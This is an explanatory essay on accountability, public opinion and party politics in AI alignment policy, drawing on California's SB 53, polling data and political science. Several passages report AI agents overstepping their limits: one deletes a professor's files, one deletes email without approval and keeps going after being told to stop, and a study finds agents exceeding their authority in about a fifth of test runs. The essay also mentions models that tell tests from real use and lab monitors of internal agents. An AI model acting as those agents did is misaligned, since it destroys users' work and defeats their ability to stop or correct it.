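# Public pressure, blame and party politics in AI alignment policy

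## Who can be held to account for how AI models behave?

AI alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its developers and users intend and stay within the limits they set. Much of that work is technical, but how well a company must do it before releasing a model is partly a political decision, because governments can set requirements and, in a democracy, voters choose the people who set them. People can also disagree about whose intentions or values a system should follow. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as a system's tendency to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. These may belong to a developer, a user, a particular community or society as a whole, so a model could do exactly what its developer wants and still violate the values of everyone else.

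Public argument about alignment mostly concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Laws need a more precise definition. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) counts a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, a database of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law requires a state department to reconsider the definition every year, presumably because computing power is only a proxy for capability.

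Model misbehaviour is conduct by an AI model that its developer did not intend or had forbidden, whether or not a user prompted it. On 4 November 2026 William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, was using Anthropic's AI model Claude to renumber some pages when it deleted his syllabus for the term and a year of lecture notes on constitutional law. He recovered the files only because the storage service Dropbox had kept older versions that Claude could not access, as Cross (2026) reported in *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes*. Claude's apology then included the words "I deleted your files through my own carelessness", according to Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus*.

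Little harm came of it. But it is surprisingly hard to say who, if anyone, owed Baude an explanation.

### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, Mark Bovens's 2007 article on how to judge the institutions of the European Union, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum might be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. People often use "accountable" more loosely, as a compliment for anyone who behaves openly and fairly, but an observer can test Bovens's narrower definition against a case.

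The duty to give an account matters because an actor that is free to decide what account to give, or whether to give one, is merely supplying information, as a company does when it chooses to publish its safety tests. Bovens requires only that consequences be possible. They can be formal, like a fine, or informal, like a ruined reputation. A body other than the one that hears the account may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament then puts pressure on the minister.

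Transparency alone fails this test, since publishing something does not oblige any particular forum to examine it. This matters for SB 53, which an analysis for a California State Assembly committee describes as a very light-touch measure that relies on transparency to secure safety and accountability. The think tank Brookings sees the bill as an attempt to turn companies' voluntary commitments into public accountability that someone can monitor and enforce. On Bovens's terms, Brookings is right only if companies can be penalized for breaking their duties. They can, but the penalty is small for the companies with the heaviest duties, which have yearly revenue above $500 million. Legislators cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature.

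Blame is the judgement that a particular person or organisation is at fault for a harm. Unlike accountability, it needs no forum and no duty to reply. People can blame a company that has no duty to answer them, and an auditor can hold a company to account without finding it at fault. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) does connect the two, treating harm from someone's blameworthy action as almost always enough to give the injured person a place in the forum, with standing to demand explanations.

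Legal liability is narrower still. It means that a court can order someone to remedy a harm under existing law. Bovens calls legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because courts work from detailed standards. Those standards are unsettled for AI, partly because, as Bengio and colleagues note, harms are hard to trace to a specific design choice when developers, application builders, deployers and users all contributed.

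It is unclear whether the model itself could be held to account. Claude's apology had the form of an account, in that it described the conduct and accepted fault. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies much the same definition as Bovens and concludes that too often people cannot question today's AI, enter into a discussion with it or sanction it. The first part of that conclusion looks dated, because chatbots now answer questions about their conduct. But their answers are poor evidence, because researchers often cannot trace how a given input produced a given output. It is also unclear what a sanction would be. A developer can retrain a model, but that is closer to repairing a machine than to punishing an official. *Follow the Norm* (2026) describes a tension between AI systems' lack of moral standing as persons and their humanlike manner, which encourages users to treat them as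 accountable persons.

Bovens's term "control" describes what people exercise over a model better than "accountability" does. Control includes orders and any other means of directing conduct in advance, and it doesn't require whoever is being directed to justify anything. Accountability has to rest with the people and organisations who control the model.

### The chain from voter to model

Bovens describes political accountability as a chain. Voters delegate power to representatives, representatives to ministers (at least in parliamentary systems), and ministers to officials, and each group answers to the one that delegated power to it. AI policy adds private companies, then models and their users, to this chain. Nobody delegated public authority to Anthropic or OpenAI. They can still be held to account in principle, since courts judge people who were never their agents, but without that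 delegation a politician can require of a company only what some law allows.

Voters can remove a politician on election day, but they can demand little else by right. Ballots also don't record voters' reasons, so a vote against a legislator over AI looks the same as one over petrol prices. Much of what voters know about the candidates comes from campaigns, and in the United States much of the campaign money passes through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give the money to candidates.

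Voters usually cannot see whether a politician's AI law achieved anything. Under SB 53, developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law exempts those reports from the state's public records act. Starting in 2027, the public will instead get a yearly report with the incidents anonymised and aggregated. Trade secrets and security are respectable reasons for this, and officials may pass the reports themselves to the legislature and the governor. But voters will not learn from the yearly report which company had the incidents or whether the rules made any difference. Newspapers fill some of the gap. Bovens counts the media as an informal forum of growing power, and Baude's lost notes became public through the press.

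Politicians can bind companies by law. Under SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and comply with it. When they release a new frontier model, they must summarise their risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. They must also send the state regular confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Any frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it threatens imminent death or serious injury. These duties fall on the company as a whole, which Bovens would recognise as a way to avoid "the problem of many hands", the difficulty outsiders have in working out which member of a large organisation did what.

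These duties cover only serious risks and incidents, not losses such as deleted lecture notes. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A critical safety incident must involve such a harm, a death or bodily injury, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe more likely.

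In a federal country, accountability also depends on whether state or federal politicians set the rules. Under preemption, a federal rule overrides state laws on the same subject, so Congress could cancel much of California's SB 53 whether or not it put anything comparable in its place. (SB 53 itself overrides local regulation of frontier models.) A Californian who disliked the result would have to take it up with members of Congress, most of whom answer to voters in other states.

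Politicians also have trouble finding out what AI companies do. Developers know what data they trained on, what safety problems came up during development and how their models did on internal tests, but Bengio and colleagues report that much of this stays undisclosed. Companies also run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) examine how far companies now leave AI research to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. They find that companies disclose this voluntarily and sporadically, each using its own measures. Even in what they call the most extensive independent assessment to date, redactions hid most of the decisive evidence, and a planned check on how much computing power goes to safety was dropped partway through. They write as advocates of compulsory reporting,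 but many of their figures come from the companies' own publications.

Companies have more power over models than anyone else in the chain. They choose the training data and objectives, test the resulting model, set limits on it, monitor its use and can withdraw it. But they lack a reliable understanding of what they have made. A training objective captures only part of what a developer wants. For example, a model may learn to predict the next word when the real aim is a helpful and accurate product. Safeguards that work in English can fail in languages that were rare in the training data. Bengio and colleagues also report that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour in use than it used to be.

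According to Pistillo and colleagues, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 records of internal agent activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, a monitor flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the company took another two and a half hours to stop the run. None of this proves negligence, since most of the activity is presumably harmless and no workforce could read it all. But it limits what a company can truthfully tell a regulator, because the company's account of its own models depends on what other software flagged for human review.

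Users write a model's instructions, decide which files or accounts it can reach and can take that access away. They can complain to the company, leave it for a competitor or, in some cases, sue. They cannot inspect the training, and they may not know whether the model is still working from the instructions they gave. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) describes how Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an open-source agent called OpenClaw to her email in February 2026. She told it to suggest deletions and to do nothing until she approved. Her large inbox seems to have filled the model's working memory and pushed that rule out. The agent began deleting mail and carried on when she told it to stop, so she had to run to her computer to halt it. Her case suggests that expertise gives users little protection. The same article cites an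 October 2026 study from Northeastern University and Carnegie Mellon in which agents went beyond the authority their users had granted in 19.2 per cent of cases. That figure comes from test runs, so it is weak evidence of the rate in everyday use.

### In what sense the public answers for AI

In Bovens's chain, everyone in the middle is a forum for one party and an actor before another. Voters are only a forum, because they judge others and nobody may summon them to justify a vote. The public is therefore not strictly accountable for AI policy, though it is answerable in the weaker sense that its choices help produce the policy and it has to live with the results.

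If most voters say they want companies to make AI safe but choose between candidates on prices, immigration or party, a politician who ignores AI safety loses nothing by it, and other politicians will notice. In that case AI safety lacks salience, which is how much an issue matters to people, as distinct from which side of it they take. A forum essay, *Only Politics Can Prevent Extinction*, similarly argues that politicians are slow to change their minds without a pressure campaign aimed at elections. It gives marijuana legalisation as an example of a popular policy that stalled. The example is only suggestive, since popular policies also stall for other reasons, such as legislative rules or organised opponents.

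It would be harsh to call voters hypocrites for caring about AI but voting on other issues. They have one vote to cover dozens of issues, and the candidates may hold the same view of AI or none at all. But a politician can't tell from the election result whether voters set AI aside reluctantly or didn't care about it.

Users can sometimes be accountable in the full sense. *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) follows earlier work in listing them, alongside developers and decision-makers, among the actors who must justify what they did with an AI system. Some users already answer to a forum that can impose penalties, as when courts have penalised lawyers who cited false information generated by AI. In *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*, Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) argue that shaming individual users draws attention away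 from the companies and governments that could change the systems, and that a small notice saying a chatbot can make mistakes leaves the checking to customers. They accept that users keep some responsibility. Their evidence that one kind of blame crowds out the other comes from debates about climate change, and the effect has yet to be shown for AI.

A fair division of blame would depend on what each party could control and know. A lawyer can look up a case before citing it, but Baude had no particular reason to expect that renumbering pages would put his notes at risk. Yue called her episode a "rookie mistake", but the people who built the software also bore some responsibility.

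Whether the chain works in practice depends on whether public pressure moves policy, whether blame falls on those whose conduct it can change, and whether group loyalties interfere. The effect of public pressure is hard to establish because, as Bovens points out, actors often anticipate a forum's verdict and adjust beforehand. A politician may act on AI out of fear of an election that is then decided on other issues, so a shortage of defeated incumbents would not show that pressure has no effect. Anger at a chatbot changes nothing by itself, and anger at a user may only lead that person to keep better backups. Anger at a company or a legislature could change how the next model is trained, provided some consequence can follow. Bovens's forum judges an actor on its conduct, but voters may excuse a decision on AI when their own party makes it and condemn the same decision from the other side.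 If they do, politicians have much less reason to care what the decision is.

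## What does the public want done about AI, and how much does it matter to people?

Most Americans want the government to do more to control AI, and pollsters find this more or less however they ask. One of the better recent samples comes from the polling centre AP-NORC, which interviewed 2,140 adults in late September 2026 from a panel it selects at random instead of letting people volunteer. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8 per cent too slowly. About eight in ten said that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

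Other polls that autumn got similar answers. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026), published on 30 September, found that 91 per cent of adults thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI. Offered four options for the pace of development, 47 per cent wanted companies to slow down and another 30 per cent wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. In October, *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Navigator Research, 2026) found that 66 per cent wanted more regulation, up six points since December, and 12 per cent wanted less. Majorities of both parties wanted more. *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (Millman, 2026) reported another majority for regulation the day before the November elections.

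The latest Pew Research Center survey is about healthcare, but it helps show what kind of control people want over AI. Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini (2026), in *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare*, surveyed 3,488 adults in June. Most were willing to let AI do administrative work and some medical tasks if a person reviewed the result, yet 60 per cent were uncomfortable with AI being involved in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* also reports wariness, with more people than in past years saying that AI does more harm than good, even though 70 per cent now consider themselves knowledgeable about it, up from 64 per cent in 2024.

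### The AI Policy Institute survey

The AI Policy Institute's survey *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) covers more specific policies than "more regulation". The institute describes its research as independent, but it campaigns for AI regulation and wrote the questionnaire itself. It surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels on 10 and 11 June 2026.

Most of its questions made people choose between two policies. Mandatory safety and security standards beat no regulation by 78 per cent to 8. They also beat, by 66 to 21, a temporary ban on more powerful systems that would last until research proved them safe. That ban beat no regulation by 63 to 17. Voters preferred compulsory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review, by 65 to 22. Only 16 per cent would stop states from regulating AI, while half would let the states act until Congress passes a federal law.

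These results show a coherent order of preference, with standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. But the wording probably widened the margins. The standards option mentioned guardrails to stop people using AI to make bioweapons and to stop AI evading human control, so people with no particular view on AI policy could have picked it because they firmly oppose bioweapons. The no-regulation option put all responsibility for illegal activity on users.

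The institute points out that in 2023 it paid YouGov, an established polling company, to repeat some of its questions, and that the answers were close. This gives some reason to trust the institute's panels, but it can't show whether the wording of the questions affected the answers, because YouGov used the same wording.

In the survey, 86 per cent agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch. This is the survey's most quotable number but among its least informative, because the question mentioned no downside and didn't say how the switch would work, so it's hard to think why anyone would disagree. A law would have to specify whether the switch cuts power to a data centre, blocks customers' access to the model or does something else, and people who like the idea could easily disagree about that.

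### An experiment in seven countries

Political scientists have a better way to find out what people value when they can't have everything, called a conjoint experiment. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran one in December 2025 with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. Each person chose between two proposals for regulating AI, nine times. The proposals varied in whether they aimed to strengthen people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation, whether government authorities or technology firms would develop them, and whether they would apply nationally or internationally.

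A computer set these features at random, so across thousands of pairs, the safety proposals were similar to the innovation proposals in every respect except purpose. Any difference in how often people chose them must therefore come from the purpose. People didn't have to explain which feature mattered to them, something they may not know.

People chose about 56 per cent of the proposals that put safety first and 44 per cent of those that put innovation first, a gap of 12 percentage points. This understates the preference a little, because in about 43 per cent of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not affect the choice. Where the purposes differed, these figures imply that people chose safety roughly 60 per cent of the time, which is a clear preference but a much narrower margin than 78 to 8.

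The other two features mattered much less. Government authorities beat technology firms by about 3 points, and international rules beat national ones by about the same. By contrast, the AI Policy Institute's voters preferred government-led to company-led standards by 62 per cent to 24. Part of the gap arises because the experiment pools seven countries. People may also have a ready answer when a pollster asks who should write the rules, but give the matter little weight once something else is at stake.

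The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and weaker still in India. Chinese respondents also leaned towards safety, but the effect was too small to distinguish confidently from chance. Respondents in Britain, Germany, the United States and China wanted government authorities in charge. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians leaned slightly towards the companies. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people turn to private rule-makers where the state is less well equipped to govern a complex technology. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from very few countries. Respondents in five of the seven countries preferred international rules to national ones. The exceptions were the two leading AI powers, where Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference.

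Within countries, people who saw AI as risky or unpredictable put more weight on safety, as did those who expected it to affect them badly. Left–right ideology made no difference to what people wanted from regulation. People who answered three factual questions about AI correctly were more supportive of regulating it than others were, so a lack of knowledge about AI does not fully explain support for regulation.

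### How firm are these views?

Poll answers can mislead even when the sample is good. Some people tend to agree with whatever statement an interviewer puts to them, perhaps out of politeness or because objecting takes more thought. This tendency, called acquiescence or agreement bias, may have inflated the off-switch figure and two others from the same survey, since all three came from agree-or-disagree questions. In the other two, 84 per cent agreed that Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI, and 82 per cent that companies shouldn't build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. When the institute instead had people choose between different kinds of oversight, 62 to 78 per cent chose the stricter option. Agreement bias would be expected to produce a gap in this direction, but the topics differ, so the gap doesn't measure the bias.

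Agreement bias can't explain the whole pattern, though. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites an international survey from October 2022 in which 71 per cent disagreed with the statement that AI regulation is not needed. Anyone who agreed with that statement out of habit would have been counted as opposing regulation.

Small changes of wording also matter. Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), a slide deck from a polling firm that tests messages for Democrats, reports that 18 per cent of Americans were optimistic about AI's long-term impact on society in one question, while 44 per cent were optimistic about its future development in another. The questions differed slightly and offered different sets of answers, but a campaigner could use either result to describe how Americans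 feel about AI.

In the same deck, 52 per cent were concerned that they or someone in their family would lose a job in the coming year, but 56 per cent were concerned that this would happen because of AI. The second number should be smaller, since losing a job to AI is one way of losing a job. The most likely explanation is that mentioning AI gave people a reason to worry that they had not been thinking about.

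That explanation comes partly from the political scientist Philip Converse. In "The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics" (1964), he examined the answers that the same Americans gave interviewers in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On some issues, such as whether the government should leave electric power and housing to private business, many people switched sides and then switched back. Their answers differed little more over four years than over two, which would be unlikely if they had been gradually changing their minds. Converse concluded that a minority held real and stable opinions, while many of the rest had no opinion and produced an answer on the spot because they were asked.

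Later scholars objected that vague questions can produce unstable answers even from people with settled views. Testing whether answers are stable still requires asking the same people again, and AI polling is poorly set up for that. As late as April 2025, Dreksler and colleagues knew of no comprehensive, long-running survey of American attitudes to AI, let alone one that followed the same people over time.

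Lundgren and Tallberg's data contain some signs that opinions are weakly held. About 39 per cent of their respondents failed an attention check, though it was a demanding one that told them to ignore the apparent question and tick "Radio" and "TikTok". People chose whichever proposal came first 55.8 per cent of the time, so being listed first gave a proposal an advantage of almost 12 percentage points, about as much on average as putting safety ahead of innovation.

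Yet careless answers of this kind would not create a majority for safety. The order of the proposals was random, and people who choose at random split evenly, which moves the result towards 50–50. Consistent with this, preferences were slightly stronger among respondents who passed the attention check. Answers made up on the spot but not at random are a more serious worry, because "safety" and "standards" sound good and a person with no opinion could choose them every time.

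One way to test how much people care about AI rules is to mention a drawback and see whether support falls. When Quinnipiac asked whether companies should have to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", 86 per cent said yes. In a September 2025 Gallup poll with a similar condition, 80 per cent supported keeping rules on AI safety and data security, according to *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a list compiled by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. These results would be stronger evidence if slower development were a drawback for the people answering.

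 But most Americans already think AI is moving too fast, and for them a slowdown is a benefit.

Other polls tend to mention costs that fall on somebody other than the respondent. Blue Rose Research, for example, found 58 per cent in favour of helping workers who lose their jobs to AI even if that limits technology companies' profits, but few people own enough of those companies to be bothered by lower profits. Pollsters could test support harder by asking two random halves of a sample about the same proposal and telling only one half that it might mean higher prices, fewer jobs or delayed medical treatments for them.

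Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57 per cent would ban local data centres if the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38 per cent would if the alternative was data centres with guardrails. Support for a ban on more powerful AI fell further, from 63 per cent when the alternative was no regulation to 21 per cent when it was mandatory standards. The 63 per cent figure therefore mostly reflects dislike of having no rules rather than demand for a ban.

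### How much AI matters to voters

A person can hold a sincere and stable view on AI and never act on it. Pollsters measure salience, or how much an issue matters to people, in two ways that give very different results. Unprompted questions let people name the issues that matter to them, while prompted questions supply the issues, usually as a list to choose from.

Gallup asks the best-known unprompted question, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" (Gallup, 2026). Few people name AI. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for it, and the nearest, the advancement of computers and technology, stood at 1 per cent or less in every month from March to September 2026. In September, 30 per cent named the government or poor leadership, 13 per cent the cost of living and 10 per cent immigration.

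Gallup may have counted some concern about AI under other categories. Its staff could reasonably file "AI is taking our jobs" under unemployment, and 5 per cent of answers in September went into a catch-all for other non-economic problems. The way pollsters group answers makes a big difference to the results. WashU's *Americans' Top Concerns Reflect Both Common Ground and Partisan Splits* explains that counting only exact words gives every issue a low share, and even "inflation", the leader, got between 6.1 and 7.5 per cent. But unemployment never rose above 3 per cent in Gallup's figures for those months, so that category can't contain many answers about AI.

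More people pick AI as a priority when pollsters give them a list of issues, and the share who do so has risen steeply. Navigator Research asks people to choose the five issues that the president and Congress should focus on. In December 2025, 7 per cent included AI. The share was 11 per cent in August 2026, 16 per cent in September and 21 per cent in early October, the largest increase of any issue on the list that year. By then AI was level with crime and taxes, but far behind inflation and the cost of living, which 61 per cent chose. Early in 2026, Blue Rose Research found that AI had gained more in importance over the previous year than any other issue it tracked, though it still ranked 29th out of 39.

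Two pollsters found that AI rose faster than other issues in 2025 and 2026, so the evidence for this is fairly good. However, an issue can rise quickly more easily when it starts near the bottom. More than two-thirds of the increase in Navigator Research's figures came after August, when there were, in the words of Quinnipiac's release, "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". If the news drove the rise, it could reverse when there is less such news. Gallup's unprompted series showed no comparable rise up to September, but it ends just before Navigator Research's highest reading.

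The share of people who name AI as a top issue depends on how many issues they can pick, as well as which ones are listed. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) discusses a poll of 3,008 registered voters that the magazine The Argument ran between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Voters could pick only two issues, rather than five, and 6 per cent picked AI. Yet 27 per cent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and nearly all of them, 25 per cent of the whole sample, left AI out of their top two.

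Taken literally, this is bizarre, because it is hard to see what could matter more to someone than the likely extinction of humanity. I suspect Converse's explanation covers many of these respondents, and that they had never considered the question and answered "likely" without holding a belief about it. Others may think no politician can prevent extinction, or expect it in some distant century.

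 Jain's own reading is that the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

Personal experience may be starting to change that. In Saad's *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (2026), 27 per cent of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did it. The comparison shows that an issue can suddenly matter much more to voters, but it is less useful as a forecast, because that ruling came on a single day and voters knew which party had wanted it.

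*The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) reports that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war ranked highest when Gallup asked about priorities shortly before the midterms. A legislator could safely conclude from all these polls that a vote for AI safety rules would offend few constituents. It is much harder to say how many would punish a vote against them. Even in October 2026, about four in five Americans left AI out of their top five issues, and those who included it would not necessarily change their vote over it.

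## When does public opinion change what politicians do?

When American policy changes, it usually moves in the same direction as public opinion has moved. But even very large majorities often fail to get the changes they want. Political scientists established both points by comparing old polls with what the government did next.

Page and Shapiro (1983), in *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, compared changes in public opinion with changes in policy from 1935 to 1979. Using questions that pollsters had repeated over time, they found 357 cases in which opinion had shifted significantly, and checked what had happened to the policy about a year later. Policy hadn't changed in a third of the cases. Where it had, it moved in the same direction as opinion about two-thirds of the time, compared with the half expected by chance. The match was closest when the shift in opinion was large and lasting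 and the issue was salient. Laws can also change opinions, but Page and Shapiro concluded that opinion affected policy more than the reverse.

Two-thirds is probably too high for policy in general, because pollsters mostly ask about issues that are already in the news. The figure also describes shifts in opinion, but on AI the high initial support for regulation is more striking than the shift. Dreksler and colleagues cite surveys in which support rose from 57 per cent of Americans in 2020 to 66 per cent in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

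In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined whether a standing majority gets the policy it wants. Their database covered 1,779 policy issues between 1981 and 2002, according to The Journalist's Resource, a site that summarises research for reporters. For each proposed change, they estimated what people on middle and high incomes wanted, recorded where the major interest groups stood, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. When about 80 per cent of the public favoured a change, it happened only about 43 per cent of the time. Opponents can stop a bill at many points in the American system, which gives an advantage to people who want to keep things as they are. Polls on AI safety rules also report majorities of roughly 80 per cent.

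Gilens and Page became famous for a different result: once they took account of what the affluent and interest groups wanted, average citizens appeared to have "little or no independent influence" on policy. The main statistical objection is that middle-income and affluent Americans mostly want the same things. The correlation between the two groups' preferences was about 0.78, where 1 is a perfect correlation. A regression can separate the groups' influence only where their preferences differ, and there a small error in measuring what either group wanted can lead to influence being attributed to the wrong one. Bashir (2015) argued that the model was prone to underestimate middle-income citizens' influence by a wide margin, and that the two groups got their way at similar rates when they strongly disagreed. The objection is a good one, but it doesn't affect the 43 per cent figure, which is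 a count of outcomes and needs no regression.

Some of the gap between opinion and policy may arise because politicians misjudge what voters want. Broockman and Skovron (2018), in *Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion among Political Elites*, asked 3,765 state-level politicians in 2012 and 2014 what their constituents thought about nine issues. Politicians of both parties greatly overestimated support for conservative policies, and Republicans accounted for most of the error. In an earlier version of the research, described by Good Authority, a political science site, conservative politicians were off by more than 20 percentage points on average. An error that size would lead a politician in an evenly divided district to believe that 70 per cent of voters held the conservative view. Campaigns and elections did not seem to correct these misperceptions.

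AI was not among the nine issues, but if politicians see regulating companies as a liberal cause, they may underestimate how many of their voters want AI regulated. The political scientists Alexander Furnas and Tim LaPira found a different error among unelected people who influence policy, such as officials, lobbyists and journalists. Whatever their politics, these people overestimate how much the public agrees with them, according to the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*. A legislator's adviser who thinks AI rules are premature would then tend to report that voters think so too.

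### Quiet politics

Companies' advantages over voters are greatest when the public isn't paying attention. Culpepper (2011), in *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, studied who makes the rules on hostile takeovers, in which a buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can bring layoffs and reorganisations, but the public rarely pays attention to the rules, and parties and legislatures mostly stay away, so organised managers write the rules themselves. Culpepper attributes this to their skill at lobbying and to legislators' deference, and gives campaign donations much less weight. A legislator who knows little about takeover law, and whose voters never ask about it, has no obvious reason to overrule the people who work with it every day.

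In a later chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*, Culpepper summarizes the argument as "business power goes down as political salience goes up". Once voters are paying attention, deferring to business becomes risky for politicians, and a rival party can gain by attacking them for it. Companies can still win, but they have to make their case in public, where knowing the right committee staff helps less.

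One weakness of the theory is that the political contest itself affects salience. *Quiet Politics and the Power of Business*, the introduction to a set of articles on Culpepper's idea, treats salience as something people construct. Companies can try to keep an issue dull, and campaigners can try to make it exciting. An issue might also become salient because business was already losing and politicians saw an easy target, in which case its salience would be partly a result of business's weakness. Ten years on, Culpepper still thought quiet politics was common, even though populism had made politics in general much louder (*Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times*, 2021).

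For AI, the theory predicts that companies will lose ground on questions simple enough for voters to follow, such as whether there should be safety rules at all, and keep their advantage on the details. Most of alignment policy consists of details, such as how much computing power makes a model a frontier model, what counts as an incident, which tests a developer must run and who may see the results. Few voters will ever have a view on these, and the companies employ many of the people who understand them. A popular law could therefore pass after a heated public debate and become much weaker in the years after public attention fades, as officials write guidance and legislators adjust definitions.

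The prediction also depends on how much salience is enough, and Culpepper gives no threshold in that sentence. Polls that list issues make AI look much more salient than takeover law, but few people name AI unprompted. AI companies also don't all want the same rules. Where they disagree, a legislator can find an expert on either side and has less need to defer to anyone.

### Why attention needs a draft and a sponsor

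Public attention passes quickly, while a workable law can take years to draft. The political scientist John Kingdon built a theory around this mismatch in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), drawing on 247 interviews with officials, congressional staff, lobbyists and researchers who worked on health and transport in Washington. He described three largely independent streams. The first is problems that people want the government to fix. The second is proposals, which specialists draft, criticise and revise, often long before anyone in power is interested. The third is politics, meaning elections, changes of administration and the national mood.

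A policy window is a short period in which a problem, a proposal and political support can come together. It may open on schedule, as when a law is due for renewal, or without warning after a disaster. Someone then has to connect the problem to a proposal and find the votes. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs because they invest time and reputation in an idea in the hope of a later return. If no proposal is ready, officials can hold hearings and express concern, but attention has usually moved elsewhere by the time somebody has worked out the costs and settled the objections. A proposal also needs a sponsor with influence to move forward.

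Thomas Birkland's *After Disaster* (1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as "focusing events". He defines these as sudden, fairly rare events that do or could do harm, affect a particular place or group, and become known to the public and policymakers at almost the same time. He found that their effects on policy depended heavily on who was organised to use them. Congress had argued over liability for oil spills for well over a decade before the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in March 1989. With draft legislation and environmental groups already in place, it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990. Hurricanes did much more damage, but no comparable lobby pushed for prevention, and debate after them tended to be about relief.

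In January 2005 California's water department warned that the Central Valley's flood defences were inadequate, but little happened. Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August, and the next year Californians approved a $4.1 billion bond for flood control with 64 per cent of the vote. Support reached 67 per cent in Los Angeles County, which most of the spending would not directly protect. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, treat this case as an exception. They found that across the United States, counties with more disaster damage received more relief money but no significant increase in money for preparedness. Most disasters, then, are too small to prompt more spending on prevention.

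Only some AI harms fit Birkland's definition. A sudden attack by AI agents on a hospital would fit, but a slow loss of jobs or of human control over research would not, because it has no specific date or location. Companies may also know about an incident long before the public does. California's SB 53 keeps companies' incident reports confidential, so an event that might have focused attention can pass without the public noticing.

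An opportunity to change policy can also benefit somebody else's proposal. *Looking through a policy window*, a study of the federal AI agenda in the United States, describes advocates of AI ethics as remarkably successful in getting attention for social and ethical questions. Policy changed less than the discussion did. It remained a traditional strategy for promoting innovation, with the advocates' concerns added to it.

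### An experiment on state legislators

A proposal needs a legislator to sponsor it, and that legislator must first become interested. Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting*, tested what interests legislators with a field experiment, which studies people during their ordinary work. With an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices in late 2021, covering nearly every state legislator in the country.

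Each recipient got one of six versions of the email, assigned at random. Two were controls that gave only background on the think tank. The other four offered either a story or expert information with a fact sheet, and focused on either economic and technological competition or ethics. The competition story was about rivalry between the United States and China. The ethics story was about Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition software (Schiff and Schiff 2024, *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important*). All the emails invited the recipient to a webinar that December. The study measured engagement by whether anyone clicked on the material, registered for the webinar or attended it.

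Emails with expert information raised engagement by 28 per cent over the control email and emails with stories raised it by 34 per cent, too small a difference to show that stories work better. These are relative increases, so if 10 of every 100 offices had responded to the control email, about 13 would have responded to either of the others. Emails about ethics did as well as emails about economics, in both parties. Offices responded more in better-resourced legislatures and in states that had not yet legislated on AI.

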